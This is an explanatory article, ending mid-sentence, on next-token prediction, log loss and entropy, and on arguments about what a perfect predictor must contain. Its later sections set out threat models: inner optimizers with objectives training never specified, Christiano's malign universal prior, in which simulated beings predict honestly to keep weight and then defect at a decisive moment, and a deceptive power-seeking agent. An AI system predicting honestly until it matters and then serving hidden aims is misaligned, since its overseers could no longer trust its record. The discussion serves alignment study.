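# Arguments from perfect next-token prediction and how real language models have borne them out

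## What next-token training rewards

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, that might come next. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin in this form. Developers run trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code through the network and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and its task is next-token prediction.

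Predicting the next token can require knowledge and skill. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Continuing a conversation between two physicists takes a good deal of physics, and continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic, because storing every possible sum soon becomes inefficient. Several writers on AI safety have asked what a perfect predictor would have to contain. They conclude that it must model the world that produced the text, or imitate the people who wrote it, or do its own searching and planning. Experiments can partly settle whether real language models resemble that ideal, but interpreting them requires knowing what pretraining rewards.

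### Tokens and bits

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Capitals and spaces matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens. Token boundaries need not follow spelling either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives D/EEP/SEE/K as a typical split of DEEPSEEK, which helps explain why a model that writes fluent prose can miscount the Ds in the word.

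At each position, the model divides a total probability of 1 among all the tokens in its vocabulary. After "The food was", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" might all get a sizeable share. The training penalty, called the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and each additional bit corresponds to halving that probability.

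Suppose the prompt is "It is raining", the text goes on "so take an umbrella", and each word is one token.

| Token that came | Probability the model gave it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| so | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| take | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| an | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| umbrella | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The total penalty for the continuation is 13 bits, an average of 3.25 per token. The penalties add because the probabilities multiply, and the model gave the four words together a probability of 1/8192, or 2⁻¹³. A better model might give "umbrella" a probability of 0.97, which would cut the penalty there to 0.04 bits, a saving of just under one bit. A worse model that gave "take" a probability of one in a thousand would incur about 10 bits for that word alone. The penalty for a token has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can add far more to the total than a model can save by improving on a token it already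 predicts well.

Many papers report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. The example has a perplexity of about 9.5, as if the model had been choosing among nine or ten equally likely tokens each time. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a model that gives probability 1 to every token that actually occurs has perplexity 1, a model that gives one of those tokens probability 0 has infinite perplexity, and a model that always gives every token equal probability has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary.

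### The floor under the loss

No model can reach perplexity 1 on ordinary text, because the writer had choices. Somebody who wrote "so take an umbrella" could as well have written "so bring a coat". Let *p*(*w*) be the true probability that the next token is *w*, given everything before it, and let *q*(*w*) be the model's probability. The model's expected log loss at that position splits into two parts:

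$$\sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{1}{q(w)} \;=\; \sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{1}{p(w)} \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The step uses only the rule that log(1/*q*) equals log(1/*p*) plus log(*p*/*q*). The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token. It depends only on the source of the text, so training cannot reduce it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of *q* from *p*, which is never negative and is zero only where *q* and *p* agree. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, call it excess entropy, though excess loss is a plainer name. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) gives a short proof that the same identity holds for whole sequences. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) divides a sequence's entropy by its length to get the entropy rate, which is the lowest possible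 average loss per token.

Suppose a biased coin lands heads three times in four. Its entropy is 0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂(4), or 0.811 bits per toss. A model that treats the coin as fair has a KL divergence of 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), or 0.189 bits. The entropy and KL divergence add up to the model's loss of 1 bit per toss.

| Probability the model gives to heads | Average log loss | Excess loss |
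|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 bits | 0.189 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.811 bits | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.944 bits | 0.133 bits |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

If a coin is biased toward heads, anyone betting on single tosses should call heads every time. But a model that predicts heads with certainty incurs infinite log loss if the coin lands tails. The model with the lowest average log loss is the one whose predicted probability of heads matches the coin's true probability.

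The perfect predictor is the idealized model for which *q* equals *p* in every context, so its excess loss is zero. The perfect predictor of the coin still has an average loss of 0.811 bits per toss. A perfect predictor of internet text would reproduce common misconceptions about as often as people write them down, because it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. For simple artificial sources, a researcher can calculate *p* exactly, along with the belief state, which is the best estimate of the source's hidden condition given the text so far. Nobody can write down *p* for English, and even the entropy floor can only be estimated.

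That makes the excess loss hard to see. Arora and Goyal illustrate this with a 1971 example from Terry Winograd, in which the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader has no doubt who "they" are, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives councilmen and demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 1 bit, all of it excess. Predicting a fair coin toss also gives a loss of 1 bit, but all of it is entropy, and the two losses look identical in a training log. As Arora and Goyal point out, telling them apart requires knowing how uncertain a human reader would be.

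*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* gives three reasons why real training falls short of the perfect predictor: the optimizer may not find the best parameters, the data are finite, and the network may be unable to express the true distribution. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) similarly divides the excess loss into a part that better optimization could remove and a part that would remain for the best model of the given architecture. Kalai and colleagues give an example of the second part using a trigram model, the standard kind of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Its next-word prediction for "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" depends only on "out of", so it is the same for both. If "her mind" is the only right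 ending for the first sentence and "his mind" for the second, the model must err at least half the time across the pair, however much text it was trained on.

### An average over every token

Training minimizes the average loss over all tokens, so failing at a rare task barely changes what is being minimized. Suppose a task accounts for one token in a million, and the model fails at it completely, with a loss of 10 bits on each of those tokens where a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The failure adds 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 bits to the average. If the average would otherwise be 3.25 bits per token, it rises to 3.25001, and nobody looking at the loss curve would notice.

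A model can still learn a task that affects only a tiny fraction of tokens. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. One token in a million of that is 15 million examples, which is plenty to learn from. Whether the model learns the task depends on how the task fares against everything else competing for the same parameters and training steps.

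Michaud and colleagues built a model of this competition. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills, and that learning skill *k* lowers the loss from *b* to *a* on the fraction *p<sub>k</sub>* of tokens that need it. The average loss is the sum of *a* × *p<sub>k</sub>* over the learned skills plus the sum of *b* × *p<sub>k</sub>* over the rest, so learning the common skills first reduces it most. They tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits in a 100-bit string held an odd or even number of ones. Networks that were larger or trained longer learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved fairly suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

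The pattern is less clear in natural text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, an openly available family of language models in a range of sizes, on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss improved suddenly on some tokens, but on most it improved at several model sizes, as if many skills each helped a little. The idea that real models learn skills one by one is therefore a conjecture. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and most of the mean loss came from a minority of hard tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits each. So a model can have a low average loss while predicting many tokens almost perfectly and a few very badly.

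### Lowest loss on the corpus, lowest loss on the source

One meaning of "the model with the lowest possible loss" is the model with the lowest loss on the finite text that its developers collected. A model could reach that minimum by memorizing the text. Most long passages occur only once, so after a few words of context, a model that had stored the whole corpus could give the next token probability 1 and have almost no loss. Text outside the corpus doesn't contribute to this loss, so two models could both reach the minimum and make different predictions on every new sentence.

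The perfect predictor has the lowest loss on the distribution that the corpus came from, which would also generate new documents. Kalai and colleagues distinguish this distribution from the corpus using the example of a trivial model that repeats a random training document. If the training documents contain no errors, the model's output doesn't either, but the model fails to match the distribution, which is the aim of pretraining.

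Matching the source's distribution constrains a model on new prompts, but only in proportion to how often the source produces them. Very rare prompts therefore have almost no effect, and prompts the source never produces have none. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be unusual enough to make some models answer wrongly.

Of the two minima, large models seem to approach the one that does not require memorizing the corpus. Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can store by training GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they trained on real text instead, models memorized until that capacity was full, and then the specific memories shrank as the models picked up reusable patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model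 with 8 billion parameters could store 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. The capacity figure comes from much smaller networks and isn't universal. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different family of Transformers, the network design that nearly all language models use. At either capacity, a model of that size cannot memorize its whole corpus, although it does store passages and facts that recur often. Arora and Goyal add that training usually passes over each text only once or a few times, and that the loss on held-out text ends up almost equal to the loss on the training text, whereas large-scale memorization would produce a gap between the two.

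So the source distribution better describes what large-scale pretraining aims at, though a finite sample limits how close any model can get. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model with well-calibrated probabilities should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. A perfect predictor of the source would answer those questions correctly, but the corpus doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

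### Base models, prompts and weights

A base model is a network that has been pretrained but not trained further. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which typically includes fine-tuning on example dialogues and reinforcement learning on ratings of its answers. Post-training no longer aims to match the distribution of text. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gave a 70 per cent probability were right about 70 per cent of the time, but reinforcement learning made it less so. Arguments about a perfect predictor apply directly to base models, so experiments on chat assistants test them only indirectly.

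A language model can use two kinds of information. In-context information, such as a birthday the user types into the prompt, is available to the network while it computes the answer. In-weights information, such as a birthday that appeared only in the pretraining data, must be stored in the parameters. A model may handle a fact well in one form and badly in the other, so experiments have to separate the two.

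### Looking inside

Next-token training scores a model only on its predictions, so two models with the same loss might compute their probabilities in different ways. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction even though a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. The essay's technical example is a study at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network encodes quantities such as its position in the line along coiled curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody designed this method, which developed during training because it lowered the loss.

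Researchers look for such structure with two main tools. The first, a probe, is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations, the long list of numbers that the layer produces as the network processes text. The probe learns to predict some property from those activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. If the probe does well on new sentences, the property is decodable from that layer.

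A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the standard review, illustrates this with a hypothetical score of 87.8. Probes do surprisingly well even on networks with random parameters, and flexible probes can memorize their training examples. To detect memorization, Hewitt and Liang (2019) created a control task by giving the same inputs random labels, then subtracted the probe's accuracy on that task from its accuracy on the real one. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones.

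A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the property. In an experiment in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), the activations did not contain the concept being probed for. The probe's accuracy stayed at chance, 50 per cent, when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, and rose as the researchers made the two more correlated in the data. Even when a probe detects the property itself, the network may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. A probe's failure doesn't show that the property is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that the probe is too simple to detect.

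An intervention directly tests whether the model uses a property that a probe has found. The researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes two versions. Amnesic probing erases the property by subtracting the activations' component along the direction the probe relies on. If the model then does worse on a task, the erased information was contributing. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, one with the property and one without, and copies the relevant component from the first run into the second. If the second output shifts towards the first, the model was using what the probe found.

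Interventions are stronger evidence than probes, but they also have limitations. Erasing one property may damage others, so a drop in performance has more than one possible explanation. A patching result depends on which layer and token the researcher picked. An unchanged output is even harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may carry the same information along another path that the intervention didn't affect.

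## The arguments from a perfect predictor

### Modelling the source

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known argument of this kind in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that next-token prediction might let a model match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, for these reasons:

1. To predict text well, a model has to capture its statistics, which means compressing them.
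2. Compressing the statistics requires understanding what in the world produces them. Predicting the next token well, he said, means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".
3. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model can deduce those from text too.
4. Therefore a good enough model can also work out how a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive would behave.

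A better predictor is also a better compressor, because arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to store a passage in about as many bits as its log loss. "So take an umbrella", with its loss of 13 bits, would need about 13 bits.

The step from compression to understanding is harder to defend. Somebody could shorten a harbour's tide table by applying the theory of gravity to the Moon and the Sun, or by noticing that high water usually comes about 12 hours and 25 minutes after the previous one. The second method saves a lot of space without modelling the Moon or the Sun. It misses day-to-day variation, so a perfect predictor could not rely on it alone, but a good predictor could.

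A separate problem with the conclusion is that nobody of unprecedented ability wrote any of the training text, so training never tests the model's guess about what such a person would write. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from data on regular people. He expected the extrapolation to work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

By November 2025 he was putting more weight on the limits. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described pretraining data as something like the whole world "as projected by people onto text", but he also said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He added that pretraining is hard to reason about because a model may make a mistake just because the data happened to support that case poorly.

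### Exceeding the authors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, published a short essay in 2023 called "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators". GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models. Yudkowsky argues against the belief that a system trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. His main premise is that predicting a particular piece of text can take more ability than producing a realistic one.

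His clearest example is a list of triples on a web page, each consisting of a product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Suppose the writer picks 89 and 97, does one multiplication, and types "8633, 89, 97". A model reading from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict 89. Trial division would test 24 primes, from 2 up to 89. A model that cannot factor, but has learned that both numbers are two-digit primes, might divide its probability equally among the 21 candidates, for a loss of 4.4 bits. If the writer always puts the smaller prime first, the product determines the first prime, so the entropy is zero and all 4.4 bits are excess loss. Once 89 has appeared, a single division gives 97.

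The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. A model that cannot factor would lose nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime. The perfect predictor would lose none, so it would have to be able to factor the product. If the writer had put the primes first, predicting the product would have taken only multiplication.

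Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper can be harder than writing it, because the writer already knows what the experiment found. A model has to predict, in one pass per token, text that somebody polished for hours. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make also requires more than being error-prone. He compares the predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

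He concludes that next-token prediction keeps rewarding extra ability after a model reaches human level. He also concludes that, because the task is different from being a human, and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. He does not claim that GPT-4 was anywhere near perfect prediction, and says that GPT obviously wouldn't succeed on large primes.

In a long critical reply, one commenter accepts the first conclusion but disputes the reasoning behind the second. The commenter argues that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that with no limit on accuracy this task is as hard as predicting the internet. Physicists at a particle collider, for example, are in effect predicting their instruments' readings. Yudkowsky is therefore comparing an unlimited version of the GPT task with humans as they actually are. The commenter thinks it is more useful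 to ask how a system with limited computing power allocates it. Such a system would waste effort by modelling somebody's random slips in detail. For systematic errors, the method that needs the least computation may be to reproduce the thinking that causes them, which would make the model more like a human.

Yudkowsky answered that he had only been rebutting the claim that training on human text limits a model to human ability, and the critic agreed that this claim is wrong. The argument does show that a model predicting as well as a human still has loss left to remove, but whether training can remove it depends on the network, the data and the computing budget. Large primes are a bad case on all three counts, since such lists are rare and learning to factor four-digit numbers doesn't help with 600-digit ones.

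### Simulating agents

In September 2022, a few months before Yudkowsky's essay, the pseudonymous researcher janus published "Simulators", about what kind of thing a GPT would be if its loss kept falling. Earlier writers on AI safety had described a few kinds of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains them with the example of global warming: one AI works to stop it without further human intervention, a "genie" carries out single orders, and an "oracle" answers questions about how to stop it. A GPT fits none of these descriptions, because it will continue a speech for either side of a debate and will complete a wrong answer if the text so far makes one likely.

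The argument in "Simulators" goes roughly as follows.

1. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the rule by which each token followed from the text before it. janus calls matching that rule the simulation objective.
2. Anyone can sample a token from the model, add it to the prompt and repeat, which turns a predictor of single tokens into a process that unfolds over time.
3. As the loss falls, the resulting texts become statistically harder to tell from real ones, including texts by and about people who pursue goals.
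4. During pretraining the model never generates text, so training cannot reward it for the consequences of what it generates.

In janus's account, goals belong to the characters in the text, called simulacra, and the predictor, called the simulator, need not have any. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes a test and one who fails it, and we attribute the failure to the student rather than to the laws. Likewise, a wrong answer from a GPT may reflect the character that the prompt set up. janus also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model with a prediction objective can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own power.

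Premise 4 matters because an agent that valued accurate prediction might try to make text easier to predict. Some training methods reward something similar. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. janus mentions such a network that always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, since hands are hard to draw. A next-token predictor can't make its text easier to predict during pretraining, because the next passage comes from the corpus whatever the model predicted for the last one.

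janus makes the claim only for a GPT that is "inner-aligned", meaning that its learned computation is directed at prediction. In a footnote, janus concedes that the incentive isn't strictly limited to the next token, because training also rewards work done at one token that helps the model predict later ones. janus also raises the possibility that many different "laws of physics" fit the training text equally well but diverge elsewhere.

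In the essay, janus wrongly cited the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that chooses actions in games and control tasks, as proof that a predictor can far outperform the behaviour it learned from, even random behaviour. The model's developers replied that, when trained on random behaviour in simulated control tasks, it had reached only 4 per cent of the performance it reached when trained on expert behaviour.

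The sharpest criticism came from Habryka, who wrote in a later review that "the core thesis is wrong", as quoted by violet hour, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum. Habryka used Yudkowsky's examples against janus. Suppose a web page gives a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse, and then the original text. The person who made the page started with the text, so simulating that person step by step would not produce the text from the hash. A model that could produce it would have to be solving the problem in some other way. Habryka expected much of what GPT-4 does to be problem-solving of this sort.

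Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward, and suggested that janus might have chosen a better word. Much of this dispute depends on what "simulation" means. In one sense, the simulation is the growing text, and the network is the rule that extends it. That claim is uncontroversial, and fits janus's later remark that the essay mostly states obvious things. In another sense, the network internally runs a model of the writer's mind or surroundings. This is a claim about mechanism, and neither the loss nor the generated text can establish it.

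In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models, while predicting text, sometimes infer an approximate, partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation then influences their predictions. He demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe every statement in both sets, even those that contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten statements that the author believes.

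If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, the perfect predictor's probabilities are easy to calculate. An O-type author picks from set A half the time and an A-type author always does, so each statement from A halves the odds that the author is O-type.

| Statements so far, all from set A | Probability that the author is A-type | Probability that the author is O-type | Probability that the next statement is from A |
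|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 1/33 | 65/66 |

Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type 98 per cent of the time. Under the assumptions in the table, and counting each statement as one token, no method could do better than 97.9 per cent, because one O-type article in sixteen opens by chance with five statements from the same set. So the activations seem to contain nearly all the available information about the author's type. The network also used this information to generate text. When Andreas set its starting state to the average state for A-type articles, 89 per cent of the articles it generated were A-type and the rest were O-type.

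Andreas stresses that the network as a whole is not an agent, since its articles contradict each other and it has no single view of the encyclopedia's world. As evidence from natural text, he cites an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether a review was positive. It predicted star ratings (reduced to positive or negative) with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews that the network wrote. However, representing tone falls far short of representing beliefs and goals. Andreas also gives an example in which a version of GPT-3 continued a sentence whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. The model wrote that she always made it when the narrator was a child, which no author with consistent beliefs would write.

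Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that a capable predictor needs some model of the world around each author as well as of the author, because what people write depends on their circumstances. This model would probably be detailed near the writer and sketchy further away. They compare a language model to a predictor of camera footage, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including what people post online and how developers scrape and filter it.

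The comparison also shows a limit, since a perfect predictor of a camera's footage would reproduce whatever misleads the camera. If a thief stole a diamond from a vault and put up a screen that made it appear still to be there, the predictor would still show a diamond. In the same way, a prompt is evidence that certain text exists, whether or not the text is true. Hubinger and colleagues think current models can plausibly be understood as predictors of this kind, but they list eight alternatives, including a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent seeking power. They warn that a model known only to have trained on prediction "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution".

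### Containing optimizers

Hubinger was also the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which distinguishes being optimized for something from optimizing for something. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters for ones that perform well. The trained network usually isn't an optimizer. An image classifier, for example, has low error because training selected for it, and it doesn't search for anything itself. But a network could also run its own search, choosing among options according to some objective. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer.

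Applied to language models, the argument would start from text that records the results of search, such as the moves of strong chess players, proofs and plans. A network that does some searching itself might predict that text better than one that doesn't, so training for lower loss could produce inner optimizers. The loss depends only on the predictions, so an inner optimizer with some other objective would have the same loss as one aimed purely at prediction if it predicted the training text equally well. The 2019 paper leaves open when learned optimizers will arise and what their objectives will be.

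Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a stranger argument in 2016 about an idealized predictor. It concerns Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for predicting any sequence of data. The method considers every program that a general-purpose computer could run. A program that is *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program. As data come in, the method discards every program whose output contradicts them. The remaining programs vote on what comes next, in proportion to their weights. The starting weights make up what researchers call the universal prior, and the probability that it assigns to a sequence *x* is

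$$M(x) \;=\; \sum_{\text{programs whose output begins with } x} 2^{-\text{length}}$$

The method is appealing because it guarantees a limit on excess loss. Suppose a program of *K* bits can calculate the true probabilities *p*. Then *M*(*x*) is at least 2⁻ᴷ × *p*(*x*), up to a constant factor that depends on the computer. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the total log loss of *M* exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most about *K* bits, however long the sequence. If *K* is 10,000 and the sequence has a million tokens, the average excess loss is at most about 0.01 bits per token. Nobody can run the method, because no procedure can determine what every possible program will eventually output.

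Christiano pointed out that some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent life might evolve in some of those universes. These beings could work out that people elsewhere might use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and that the program simulating their own universe contributes to its predictions. If they controlled the part of their universe that the program reads out, they could choose what the program predicts. They could match the real data for as long as necessary to keep the program's weight and then, at a decisive moment, predict whatever served their aims.

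Programs like these would compete with the honest program, which simulates our universe and reads off the right data. The honest program must specify where in our universe those data are, which may take many bits. The simulated civilization could instead target the data streams on which important decisions depend, which might take fewer. In that case the program simulating it would carry more weight than the honest program, which is what Christiano meant by calling the universal prior malign. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because a limit of 10,000 bits allows a thousand errors of 10 bits each, and one badly timed error might be enough to do harm.

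Real language models are very different from Solomonoff's method. No network is large enough to simulate in detail a universe that contains a civilization, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, does not weight programs by length. Christiano thinks the argument is possibly, rather than probably, correct for the advanced systems people will build. One part of the argument does apply to ordinary models, because a record of excellent predictions isn't enough to tell whether a process will keep predicting honestly or stop when it matters.

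### What the mathematics proves

The perfect predictor's probabilities equal the true ones in every context that the source produces. Multiplying them together gives the probability of a whole document:

$$q(w_1)\,q(w_2\mid w_1)\cdots q(w_n\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{n-1}) \;=\; p(w_1,\ldots,w_n)$$

So sampling from a perfect predictor one token at a time, with no prompt, produces documents with exactly the same frequencies as the source. No statistical test could distinguish the two collections. This proves janus's claim about generated text for the ideal case.

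For a prompt that the source never produces, the true conditional probability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Two perfect predictors can therefore respond to that prompt in completely different ways. Perfect prediction does constrain responses to rare prompts, but the constraint is very loose in practice because complete failure at a rare task barely changes the average loss.

The proof constrains the inside of the network very little. In the encyclopedia, the probability that the next statement comes from set A is 65/66 after five statements from A and 1/2 after a mixture of statements from both sets, so a perfect predictor has to represent those two situations differently. It could do this by keeping a probability for each type of author, by counting the statements from A and from B, or by looking up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 1,023 patterns of A and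 B that can precede a statement. All three methods give identical predictions and so have identical loss, although only the first looks much like reasoning about an author.

### Closeness, coverage and mechanism

Limit arguments use the perfect predictor to draw conclusions about real models. Because of the gaps in the proof, this inference works only if three things are true. First, real models must predict the text that matters for the claim almost perfectly (the closeness step). Second, good prediction of the training text must determine what the model does with the prompt in question (the coverage step). Third, producing the right output must require the inner structure that the argument describes (the mechanism step).

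The prime triples can fail at any of the three. A real model could have a low average loss and still be very bad at factoring, which would be a failure of closeness. It could complete triples in the format of the web page but fail when a user asks for the factors of 8633 in a sentence, which would be a failure of coverage. Or it could give the right factors because it memorized the line "8633, 89, 97", which appeared many times in its training data, without learning to factor. Testing it on numbers that weren't in its training data would reveal the memorization, but other cases need probes and interventions.

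The arguments depend on these steps to different degrees. Yudkowsky's claim that the task has no human ceiling is about the loss function, so it depends on the steps only when someone uses it to forecast what real models will do. Sutskever's claim about understanding requires closeness and mechanism, and his claim about an imagined genius also requires coverage. On the reading that Davis defends, janus's argument requires closeness and coverage but not mechanism. It requires coverage because most useful prompts never appeared at the start of a training document. Andreas's argument and the arguments about inner optimizers depend most on mechanism.

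### Where the arguments conflict

Yudkowsky and janus disagree about where a model's ability lies. janus attributes knowledge and skill mainly to the characters in the text, so a poor answer may only mean that the prompt set up a poor character. Yudkowsky attributes the hard work to the predictor, which has to infer who is writing before it can imitate them, an inference that may be harder than anything the character does. Andreas's encyclopedia fits both descriptions because the network infers the author's type and then writes like that author, but the encyclopedia's authors are too simple to show whether the inference or the imitation is harder.

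The arguments also conflict over what a model will produce when asked for more than people can do. Sutskever expects it to extrapolate to an imaginary person of greater ability. But a perfect predictor of human text would give the text most likely to follow the prompt. After a request for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, that might be an ordinary article about failed drug trials. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that the model might predict the output of another AI system, perhaps a malicious one, without its users realizing. They therefore propose choosing prompts and other conditions carefully so that the model predicts humans.

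The most basic disagreement is over whether the predictor itself could have goals. janus argues that pretraining gives the predictor no reason to care about the consequences of its predictions. *Risks from Learned Optimization* raises the possibility that a network acquires an objective that training never specified, because a network with that objective happened to predict well. These positions are compatible in principle, since janus's claim applies only to inner-aligned models. But that condition assumes the network has not acquired such an objective, which the 2019 paper leaves open.

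## How far language models are from the entropy floor of text

The closeness step requires real models to predict the relevant text almost perfectly. The broadest test compares a model's average log loss on ordinary English with the entropy floor. Researchers can measure the loss directly but can only estimate the floor. They have estimated it by having people or models predict text, and by training models of many sizes and calculating where the loss would level off.

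### Guessing and betting

If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely in English text, each character would carry log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. Accounting for how common each character is lowers this to 4.03 bits, and using the frequencies of three-character sequences lowers it to about 3.1. In 1951 nobody had tables for much longer sequences, so Shannon relied on a person's knowledge of English instead. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, trying again until each guess was right.

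In one passage of 102 characters, the guesser got 79 right on the first guess and 8 on the second. Shannon pointed out that the list of how many guesses each character took contains all the information in the passage, because the guesser's identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use it to reconstruct the text.

The counts don't determine the entropy exactly. Suppose the first guess is right 80 per cent of the time and the second guess is right the rest of the time. Perhaps every character had one continuation with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, which is an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or perhaps 60 per cent of the characters were certain and the other 40 per cent were even choices between two, which is an entropy of 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that the true value lies between these extremes. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of characters that take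 *i* guesses, the entropy *F* of the next character given the context satisfies

$$\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{1}{q_i}$$

For his main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 characters, the first guess at the next one was right 80 times in 100, and Shannon calculated lower and upper limits on the entropy of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The proof of the lower limit assumes that the guesser always tries characters in order of their true probability. People don't, but rough calculations persuaded Shannon that the limit still held. It also applies only to a reader with 100 characters of context, so the entropy rate, which allows unlimited context, could be below 0.6.

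Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, tried Shannon's guessing game on a simple computer model of letter sequences whose entropy he could calculate. With five letters of context, Shannon's lower and upper limits were 1.30 and 2.32 bits, and the entropy was 1.97 bits, about two-thirds of the way between them. He expected the entropy of real English to lie lower between the limits, which would put Shannon's result at less than about 1 bit.

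Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets. A subject starts with a capital of 1 and divides it among the 27 characters at odds of 27 for 1. Staking half of it on the character that comes next multiplies the capital by 13.5. If the capital is *S<sub>n</sub>* after *n* characters, the entropy estimate is

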